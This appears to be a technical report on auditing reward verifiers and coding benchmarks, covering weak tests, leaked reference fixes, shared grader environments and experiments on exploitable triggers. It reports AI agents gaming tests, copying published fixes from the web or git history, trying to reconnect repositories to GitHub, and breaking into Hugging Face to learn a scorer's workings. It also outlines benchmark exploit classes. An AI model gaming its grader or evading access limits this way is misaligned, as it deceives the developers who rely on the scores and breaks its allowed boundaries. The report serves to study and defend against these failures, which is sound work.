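| Test for a wrong patch | Tasks | Share of 49 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every accepted patch counts | 14 | 28.6% | 18–42% |
| It behaves differently from the reference on some input | 11 | 22.4% | 13–36% |
| A person who read it called it a hack | 8 | 16.3% | 9–29% |
| It behaves differently on an input that the issue describes | 4 | 8.2% | 3–19% |

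The intervals (calculated here with Wilson's method) are wide because 49 is a small sample. The method also requires a random sample, but Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset's order and dropped one whose reference failed. All of them come from Django or Astropy, an astronomy library, so the audit provides little evidence about the other ten projects.

A stronger attacker found many more hackable tasks. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. It succeeded on 35 tasks in at least one run. All the attacks with this model and the scripts that checked the results appear to have cost no more than about $14 in total, so there is little reason to run the attack only once.

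These attacks still used part of the reference, which a model in training normally wouldn't have. When Rajan removed it from the prompt, the average fell to 32.0%, and almost a third of the accepted patches were copies of the correct fix. A hackability rate therefore means little unless the auditor also reports which model was used for the attacks, what information it had and how many attempts it was allowed.

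There is less evidence from R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks built for training. Rajan sampled 20 tasks from six projects. Sixteen gave a usable result, meaning the reference passed and at least one of the attacker's patches could be applied. The tests accepted an attacker's patch on four of the 16. On two of those four, the attacker's description of its strategy matched the real fix, so the patch may have been correct. Rajan hadn't kept the full files and couldn't run them again to check. That leaves two to four hackable tasks out of 16. Allowing for sampling error, the rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 50%.

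### When a different patch is a wrong patch

Comparing a patch with the reference is easy to automate, but two correct patches can behave differently. For example, an issue might cover better handling of empty lists but not specify what should happen if the input isn't a list.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this kind of doubt arises. Their tool, PatchDiff, asks a language model for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to discard those with random results. PatchDiff found a difference from the reference in 29.6% of accepted patches. Wang and colleagues then examined 77 of these patches by hand:

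| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, SymPy rejected ordinary points with an error saying that their coordinates were imaginary. The patch switched off the check in that mode. The tests passed because ordinary points now worked, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject. A test that tried to create such a point showed that the patch was wrong.

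Most cases weren't so clear. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, although 29.6% behaved differently. Gupta and Joshi mention a similar result for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, from a study that also involved training a model on the weak tests. Of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed stricter ones, only about half were wrong on inspection.

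An auditor's best evidence is probably a difference in output on an input that the issue describes. A written statement of the intended result can settle many cases that the issue leaves open. A reviewer still has to check the remaining differences because some, such as the order of items in a list, may not matter.

### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack can show that a wrong patch passes the tests, but not how often ordinary models submit one. Rajan looked for wrong patches in two public sets of successful rollouts that researchers had used to fine-tune coding models. In the SWE-smith set, the creators kept each rollout because its patch had passed the tests, so the model was trained on whatever patches the tests accepted.

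| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Patches compared with the reference by running both | 873 | 485 |
| Different on an input that the issue describes | 169 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) |
| Judged wrong by a model reviewer | 60 (6.9%) | 26 (5.4%) |

The wrong fixes included two that entered the training data: a login service that no longer required a secure connection, and a program that recognised the tests' random numbers and returned stored answers. The missing security check could be an ordinary oversight, but the stored answers look much more like an attempt to game the tests.

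These rates are less certain than they appear. Rajan left out patches identical to the reference, so the share of all accepted patches that were wrong would be somewhat lower. All the reviewers were language models. A second reviewer agreed on 56 of the 60 SWE-smith patches judged wrong but marked another 32 as wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%. The sample also covered only 12 of SWE-smith's 123 projects, and Rajan didn't choose them at random.

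Newer benchmarks have a similar gap between the wrong patches their tests would accept and the ones models submit. On DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, an attacker with one or two attempts got wrong patches past the tests on nine of 112 tasks. Rajan examined 1,344 accepted DeepSWE patches from leading models, and a strict review by models confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. This is a lower bound, because the review threw out every doubtful case. Training could close the gap by reinforcing wrong patches that pass, which would lead models to submit more of them.

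Attacks can also miss weaknesses that a simple mechanical test finds. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science have data as their output, such as a table of measurements or a reconstructed map. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 of these tasks and damaged them by rescaling numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number". Five verifiers accepted a damaged output, although none of the attacks had succeeded against them. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when other important values were missing. Damaging a correct output requires no language model, so this is a good test to run first on such tasks.

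### Why 134 leaderboard entries are not 134 pieces of evidence

The first version of Rajan's paper made another claim that people may still repeat. It found that 134 systems with submitted SWE-bench results passed the 14 flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap appeared in 123 of the systems. This seemed to show that real models were benefiting from the weak tests.

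However, all 134 systems attempted the same 49 tasks. If a teacher gave 134 students the same 49-question exam and picked 14 of the questions at random, those 14 might happen to be easy, and nearly every student would do better on them. Testing more students would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't reduce the chance that the teacher had picked easy questions.

The corrected paper checks whether chance in the choice of tasks could explain the gap. It draws random sets of tasks, matched for difficulty, and counts how often their gap is at least as large as the flagged set's. For the original 14 tasks, this happened about 8% of the time. After Rajan removed the three tasks whose accepted patches were correct, the gap shrank to 7.6 points, and about 25% of random sets had a gap at least that large, which is weak evidence of any effect.

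The tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked had a much larger gap of 28.6 points, which random sets almost never reached. Overly strict tests can explain most of this gap. If no patch can pass a task's tests, the attacker can't hack it and nobody else can pass it either, so it lowers the pass rate of the unflagged group. Comparing the hacked tasks only with other tasks that the attacker could pass made the gap far less unusual (p = 0.09). The result was clearer when Rajan combined three runs of the attack (p = 0.014), so there may be a real but modest effect.

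Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that the leaderboard systems had submitted wrong patches. Someone would have to run the patches and check, as Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did.

### OpenAI's audits found mostly the opposite fault

Tests that reject correct patches are common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

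- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the issue hadn't asked for. In one case, the original developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

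These faults mainly produce false negatives. The 59.4% covers only tasks that o3 often failed. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. The audit is also almost useless for finding false positives, because a task that accepts wrong patches is easier to pass and so less likely to be among those o3 often failed.

The same audit found that models had memorised some of the fixes. GPT-5.2, for example, reproduced a Django login fix from memory, and that fix was also the reference for one of the three tasks that Rajan had to remove.

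OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher then examined the flagged tasks, and five engineers separately reviewed each one.

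The faults in this audit fell into four main categories. Three of them can cause correct or reasonable work to fail: overly strict tests, prompts that omit a requirement, and misleading prompts. Only the fourth, tests with low coverage, lets incomplete work pass, and it made up a small part of the total.

| Reviewers of SWE-bench Pro | Tasks with any serious fault | Tasks with low-coverage tests as the main fault |
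|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 (27.4%) | 4.1% |
| Engineers | 249 (34.1%) | 9.4% |

Quoting the 34.1% as the share of tasks that reward wrong work would more than triple the engineers' actual figure. The 59.4% isn't comparable with Rajan's 22.4% because the two audits examined different tasks and looked for opposite faults.

The figures of 4.1% and 9.4% may still be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and strengthened the tests for about half of them, as they had on SWE-bench Verified. Rajan's attacker later got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from a second version of SWE-bench Pro, even though its maintainers had already spent 404 engineering hours repairing or removing faulty tasks.

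The same tests can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones, for example if they require a particular function name but never include an empty input. Fixing one fault can make the other worse. Tests written to block a wrong patch may copy details of the reference that the issue doesn't require. Most of the new tests a model wrote for Rajan's audit failed on the reference. Each new test therefore has to go through the first step of the audit loop before it is used to reject programs.

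## Checking whether the agent can reach the answer or the grader

Strict tests don't prevent reward hacking if the agent can read or change them. In the earlier median task, suppose the agent has shell access to a container with a file that lists the expected outputs. Even if the designer adds enough tests to reject every other wrong program, one that looks up its answers in this file will pass. Similarly, if the test software writes its result to a file and the training code reads the reward from there, an agent that can write to that file can give itself full reward without submitting a working program.

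The comparison itself works correctly in both cases, but a verdict also depends on the tests, the expected outputs and the software that runs them. The probes in earlier sections changed only the submission, while an agent with a shell may be able to read or change these other parts too. Copied answers are especially hard to catch afterwards because a copied patch behaves exactly like the reference.

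### Five questions about access

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend checking each thing the verifier reads by asking, "what if the agent controlled this?" Five narrower questions cover most of the risks.

1. Where is the reference solution? The agent shouldn't be able to read it, or the hidden tests and scoring criteria. One simple check is to put a unique string in the reference and then search for that string from the agent's own account. This won't find other copies of the answer, such as a newer version of the program that someone has already installed in the container.
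2. What history and network access does the agent have? A code repository stores its earlier versions and sometimes later ones too, including the fix. The public web may have the fix as well, or the benchmark's whole answer file.
3. Who owns the test files? An agent may need to run some tests while it works, but the copies that decide the reward should come from the designer after the agent has finished. So should any configuration file or helper program that affects how the tests run.
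4. Does grading run in a separate, clean environment? The safest arrangement is to copy the agent's work into a fresh container that the agent has never touched. Otherwise an altered program or a process still running in the background can affect the result.
5. Does the verifier trust the agent's output? A separate container doesn't help if the verifier reads a results file that the agent could have written, runs the agent's answer as code, or pastes the answer into a judge's prompt without separating it from the instructions.

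Designers can easily protect only some of the files that affect grading. Before grading, the SWE-bench software restores the test files that the original developer changed. Wang and colleagues found that it leaves other files the agent created in place, and that one of these could change the reported test results. Nine lines of code were enough to make almost every task pass.

A fault in one task can also spread to others. In part of AgentBench, a set of varied agent tasks, the verifier ran some answers as code. One malicious answer could replace the comparison function, and every later answer would pass. Starting a fresh verifier for each rollout would confine the damage to one task, but the designer would still have to stop the verifier from running answers as code.

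Isolating the verifier does not stop an agent from finding answers that are already public. NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, had all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications in a public repository. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers, and their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks.

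Blocking a site also helps only if the agent can't get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Near-perfect scores without solving a task

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight well-known benchmarks for these weaknesses. Their automated agent solved none of the tasks on any benchmark, yet scored 100% or very nearly 100% on six of the eight. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software.

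The team then published BenchJack, a tool that guides a coding agent through such an audit. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark works, including every point where the tested agent's output reaches the verifier. It then looks for eight classes of flaw, writes an exploit, and improves it to hack as many tasks as possible. Wang and colleagues ran it on ten benchmarks with more than 8,600 tasks in total. The last column of the table counts the benchmarks in which each class was a main flaw behind the exploit.

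| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment or process | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The verifier runs text from the agent as code | 2 |
| Prompt injection | An answer can give instructions to a model judge | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The verifier accepts text that merely contains the answer | 1 |
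| Evaluation logic gaps | The verifier checks an easier property than the one intended | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The verifier relies on a result that the agent could have written | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't need | 0 |

The counts add up to 14 because four benchmarks had two main flaws. The classes also overlap. Wang and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified under untrusted output but also use it as their example of an isolation failure.

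BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Only its AgentBench score was below 90%. Its OSWorld score was therefore well above the 73% in the earlier audit, which suggests that the earlier score depended partly on the strength of the attack.

The researchers confirmed each exploit by running the benchmark's official evaluation and reading the score. They required every exploit to use a default or minimal agent and rely only on information and actions available to a model during a normal run. A successful run is much stronger evidence than a suspicious line of code. But at least one exploit seems to stretch these requirements. For WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a stand-in model answered as both the agent and the judge. Someone submitting a leaderboard entry could arrange that, but a model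 in training normally can't choose its own judge.

BenchJack's scan of the code also reported 219 distinct flaws, but the researchers built only ten working exploits. Some of the flaws may be harmless on their own. For example, internet access doesn't help an agent if there is nothing useful online. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Because one flaw in shared code can matter more than a hundred in individual tasks, the total is a poor measure of how much of a benchmark an agent could hack.

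Like Rajan's attacks, BenchJack's exploits don't show how often a model would hack on its own, and BenchJack had the advantage of access to the verifier's source code.

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but only four repairs more than halved the hack rate when BenchJack attacked again. The others failed mostly because of the benchmarks' design. For instance, if the agent and the verifier run in the same process, blocking one exploit leaves many others available.

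Up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks to below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so a different attacker might still succeed.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0 after three hours of review per task

Even thorough human review doesn't reliably find these problems. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had an adversarial agent try to cheat on it. For *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor later gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for every task, and asked it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5.

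The model gave 15 tasks a rating of 3 or lower. After reading them, jonathanpgabor decided that two of the warnings were wrong and that another three needed more expertise to judge, which leaves ten faulty tasks. (The post discloses a fellowship at Fulcrum, which makes a tool for this kind of audit.)

In the task with the lowest rating, the agent was supposed to recover lost changes to a website from the repository's history and merge them into the current version. But the verifier's reference copies of the updated files were in a folder the agent could read. The verifier checked only the final contents of the website's files, so an agent could pass by copying the reference files into the website without merging anything. Keeping the copies out of the agent's reach until grading would prevent this.

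Other audits of the same benchmark arrived at very different numbers.

| Audit | Method | Tasks affected, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| jonathanpgabor | A model rates each task's tests, and a person checks the low ratings | 10, with 3 undecided |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Automated checks and a model judge | 28 |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* | Three models try to hack each task | 47 |
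| BenchJack | An exploit attacks the environment that the tasks share | Nearly all |

These audits covered different things. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, counted defects of every kind, including instructions that were too demanding and software that had changed since the benchmark's release. After they repaired the tasks and released them as version 2.1, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, though the agents' ranking barely changed. Some of the defects had therefore been causing honest work to fail.

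BenchJack's number is much higher because its exploit didn't depend on the details of any task. A reviewer could spend three hours on each task, find nothing wrong with its tests, and still miss that the agent can alter the software that runs them. It makes sense to check the shared environment first, since a flaw there affects every task.

Auditors can find examples of successful attacks in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which collects 331 hackable environments from popular benchmarks. It includes 3,632 rollouts in which three frontier models hacked these environments and 2,352 legitimate rollouts for comparison. The collection doesn't show how common hackable environments are, because it leaves out the ones that nobody managed to hack.

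### When the fix is already on the web

Tasks built from public software projects can expose their answers to the agent, because the developers have already fixed the bug and published the solution. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the repository's history.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a larger review by Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools and trains its own model, Composer. Cursor had a model review 731 rollouts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer saw the problem and the rollout but not whether the patch had passed. In 57% of the rollouts, it found that the agent had looked up the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, the agent had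 taken the fix from the repository's history. (How far to trust a model reviewer is a separate question.)

Some agents looked for more than the fix, and one found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests and the reference patch. In another rollout, the agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the container had a newer version of the program without the bug. The agent concluded that a fix must exist and searched for it.

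Cursor then reran the benchmark with restricted access. Before each rollout, it replaced the repository's history with a single starting version and restored the original history only for grading. It also blocked network access except to approved sites for installing software packages. Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro: normal → restricted | SWE-bench Multilingual: normal → restricted |
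|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 Max | fell by less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

On the multilingual benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 with normal access but lower with restricted access. Cursor has a commercial interest in how people measure coding models, and Jain uses the results to argue for benchmarks like Cursor's own, which uses private code. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so the results don't look chosen to make its product look good.

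The fall in a model's score under restricted access is a poor measure of how often it copied. According to Jain, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. It passed 87.1% of the tasks, so it passed about 55% of all tasks after retrieving the fix. But its score fell by only 14 points when access was restricted, so it could apparently pass most of those tasks without looking anything up. It might have worked out the fixes itself or remembered them from training. The restrictions also blocked ordinary documentation, which may account for some of the fall.

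For training, the 63% is more worrying than the 14 points, because rewarding these attempts would reinforce looking up the fix even on tasks the model could have solved by itself.

The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because Cursor used older copies of the environments, from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history from theirs. The agents also tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

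### New routes to the answer during training

An agent in training has many chances to find any route left open. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from software-repair tasks. The developers knew that agents could find fixes in a repository's later history, so before training they removed its branches, its tags and its links to the online original. Later in training, the agents began trying to reconnect the repository to GitHub or download its history in other ways.

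Cleaning the repository wasn't enough while the agents could still reach the original online. Closing the first route may not have caused them to look for others, though. The team attributes the change to the model's growing ability, and a more capable model might have found the new routes anyway.

The team left the network on because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. It blocked any tool call that contained both a repository link and a word associated with network access, and told the agent why. The average rollout then grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, which the team interprets as the model learning to work on problems for longer.

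The team read rollouts by hand and reports that this rule "effectively eliminated" the hacking, but it doesn't say how many it read or how often the rule failed. Such a rule catches only the kinds of request its designers thought of. Cursor's approach of blocking everything except approved sites is safer, but an approved site can still leak the answer if it offers a later release of the software the agent is supposed to repair. The designer can prevent this by allowing only package versions from before the fix.

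### Did Xiaomi's released environments leak their answers?

Xiaomi released more than 7,000 training environments along with its MiMo-V2.6 language models in September 2026, according to TuttoAndroid's *Xiaomi apre a tutti MiMo-V2.6* (2026). CMLKevin and Sun (2026) claim in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the environments had leaks in their Git logs, the records of changes in a code repository.

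The two-thirds figure needs confirmation. CMLKevin and Sun don't explain what they counted as a leak, how many environments were checked, or whether the figure is a share of all the environments or only of those with a repository. They link to a Vals AI report on MiMo, which may be the source, but they don't attribute the figure to it. They are also seeking support for a project to audit such environments. Even if the figure is right, it would show only that Xiaomi's models could reach the answers, not that they had learned to copy them.

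The claim is plausible, though, because Xiaomi had seen the problem before. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) describes an experiment in which Xiaomi's researchers trained another model, Qwen3-32B, in environments that still contained later history. The model tended to look there for the answers, which the researchers measured by counting certain commands in the rollouts. According to the report, Xiaomi fixed the environments it had built for training and repeatedly confirmed that its own model didn't hack. If the September environments do leak, either Xiaomi didn't apply the fix to all of them or the fix missed some of the history.

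Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* points out that restoring a repository to an earlier version doesn't remove the later history, which someone has to delete separately. Some of it is easy to miss. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of frontier models on 20 coding tasks, lists several places where it can survive, including saved copies of online branches, data that no branch refers to any more, and logs of earlier changes.

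The same study notes that the commands for reading this history are common in ordinary programming work, so counting them, as Xiaomi did, can include innocent uses. A more direct check is to search everything stored in the repository, including unused data, for versions later than the task's starting point. The auditor can do this for every environment before any agent runs.

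## Which verifier errors a model learns to exploit

An audit can easily find more faults than the developer has time to fix before training. The most frequent errors aren't always the most harmful. A verifier that misjudges a fifth of all completions at random may only slow training, while one that always accepts a particular phrase can ruin the model. The auditor therefore needs to know which errors the model can learn to cause.

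### How random errors slow learning

Suppose a verifier makes its mistakes at random, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the completion is correct and not on anything else in it. A correct completion then earns reward with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns it with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference between the two is

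$$J = (1 - \text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

J is called Youden's index in statistics. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. If J is negative, a wrong answer is more likely to earn reward than a correct one.

J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (FPR), matters because GRPO compares each completion with the average of its group. If a share c of the completions is correct, the average reward is FPR + Jc. On average, correct completions score J(1 − c) above this and wrong ones score Jc below it. With J held fixed, a higher false-positive rate changes neither gap, because it raises every completion's expected reward equally. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting average gap between correct and wrong completions is J/σ.

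The invented verifier from the start of the report has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts it grades are correct. Its J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. The average reward is 0.067, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Completion | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | (0.90 − 0.067)/0.25 = +3.33 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | (0.05 − 0.067)/0.25 = −0.07 |

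Training still pushes the model towards correct answers, even though most rewards go to wrong ones. This is because each wrong answer has only a small chance of a reward, including when the same mistake has earned one before.

Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for p, the share of completions that are wrong:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, p doesn't change, and if J is negative, p rises until every completion is wrong. As long as J stays above zero, noise affects the speed of learning but not the final result. The slowdown can still be large. Late in training, doubling the steps cuts the remaining errors to a quarter if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only to a half if it sometimes does.

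Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts. But real training runs end before the model has fully caught up with one trained on clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in this experiment scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so J alone doesn't determine how much verifier errors lower the score.

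Other models have improved despite even more noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions, where J is higher. An auditor can reasonably give random errors a lower priority, but not ignore them.

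### When the model can cause the error

The calculation changes if all the errors have the same cause. Suppose the 49 completions that the verifier wrongly accepted in the invented example were all blank, and that the verifier accepts every blank completion. The false-positive rate is still 5%, and J is still 0.85.

But the verifier now rewards every blank completion and only 90% of correct ones. A blank therefore gets an average advantage of (1 − 0.067)/0.25, or +3.73, compared with +3.33 for a correct answer. Blanks are also more common than correct answers at the start. As training makes them more common still, they will eventually make up nearly all the wrong completions, so the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J falls to about −0.10.

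The trigger, the feature of a completion that makes the verifier accept it, is a blank in this example. A false positive is exploitable if the model produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. J, measured before training, can't show whether the model does so.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how much the type of verifier error matters. They trained a small Qwen model and a small OLMo model to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because a program could check every answer, they could plant an error in the verifier and still measure true accuracy. The Qwen model started at 20.6% accuracy and the OLMo model at 16.2%.

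| Planted error | Qwen's accuracy after training | OLMo's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

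Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did far less damage than accepting a single word. The results for the main errors looked similar when Egashira and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. It put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution and still got most of the arithmetic right. Accuracy stopped improving at 64.3% because the verifier gave almost every completion the same reward, which left the model little to learn from. To include "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and then made up a number as the output. It learned this way of answering along with the word, and the answers were nearly always wrong.

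Systematic false negatives did less harm because the models could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model filled its answers with repeated English words, which kept the language detector from recognizing them as English. Both then learned arithmetic, although they took longer.

A verifier that accepts a narrower range of wrong answers can also do more harm. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it allowed errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could earn reward, but the models, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate. The researchers suggest that the one-sided tolerance taught the models to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

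### Predicting the damage from a trigger

To predict what a trigger will do, Egashira and colleagues use two measurements from the model before training. The first is how often it already produces the trigger. The other is the trigger's conditional advantage, which measures whether completions with the trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

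Here S_t is the set of completions that contain trigger t, and A\* is the advantage each would get from a perfect verifier. If two completions in a group of eight are correct, A\* is +1.73 for each correct one and −0.58 for each wrong one. In that group, a phrase that appears in both correct completions and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or +0.96, while a phrase that appears only in wrong completions has one of −0.58.

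Egashira and colleagues trained the OLMo model about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any completion containing a particular three-word phrase. They describe four of these runs in detail. (The products in the table are calculated here.)

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |
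| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the model wrote "reason step by" twice as often. Training reinforced that phrase until the model did little except repeat its instructions. "Let me verify" was less common, and the model learned to answer correctly without it. The two phrases with positive conditional advantages did moderate damage, because they usually appeared in competent work.

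Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as a fall in accuracy that follows the product of the two measurements. Egashira and colleagues never multiply them, and the product doesn't rank these four triggers correctly. "Let me verify" has a lower product than "add the first" but did no visible damage. Considering the two numbers separately is safer. A trigger is most dangerous when it is common and accompanies bad work, while one that accompanies good work is more likely to limit the model's improvement than to destroy its accuracy.

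Egashira and colleagues also lowered how often "python" earned an automatic reward. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the trigger at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage depends only on the true reward, so rewarding the trigger less often wouldn't change it. The model probably stopped short of exploiting the trigger because answering correctly eventually earned more reward, since a well-trained model gets about 86% of these questions right and the trigger worked only half the time.

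These measurements are valid only for the model that produced the sample. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did not harm it. But the verifier error involving "Certainly" held this model back more than it had the original one, probably because the instruction-tuned model could already give many correct answers without the word. If the developer changes the starting model, the auditor should repeat the measurements.

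### Rare triggers and unsuitable tasks

Every phrase in that experiment appeared in at least 5% of completions. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested much rarer triggers. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for including a particular word. Prime Intellect recorded how many training steps it took for the word to appear in half the stories.

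| Hidden word | Initial frequency | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

"Tuesday" was in fewer than one in 600 stories at the start but in almost half of them by step 100, so a low initial frequency delayed the hack but did not prevent it. This seems to contradict the result for "let me verify", which was far more common but did no harm. The results may differ because the stories had no other requirements to meet, so nothing competed with the hidden reward. In the arithmetic experiment, the model could also earn reward by answering correctly, and the trigger tended to accompany wrong answers.

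Prime Intellect's other experiments support this explanation. The model wrote short texts that had to satisfy up to nine rules, such as avoiding commas or using exactly five sentences. It also earned a hidden reward for using the word "silver". Prime Intellect kept the prompts the same but changed how the verifier scored compliance with the rules.

| How the visible reward worked | Visible reward during training | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
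|---|---|---|
| All the rules at once | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all nine rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the visible task was impossible and slowest when the model was still improving at it. When every attempt gets the same visible reward, only the hidden reward distinguishes one completion from another. Similarly, the model adopted the word "silver" sooner when Prime Intellect prohibited the letter "v". The rule should have discouraged the word, but it also made the visible task harder.

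An instruction not to write about metals also seemed to speed up the hack, perhaps because it made related words more likely. These were small, inexpensive runs, and Prime Intellect gives a single figure for each condition, so a difference such as 47 versus 51 steps may be due to chance. The larger pattern is more convincing because it follows from how GRPO computes advantages. A trigger deserves more attention on tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

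### Weak tests that paid for wrong programs

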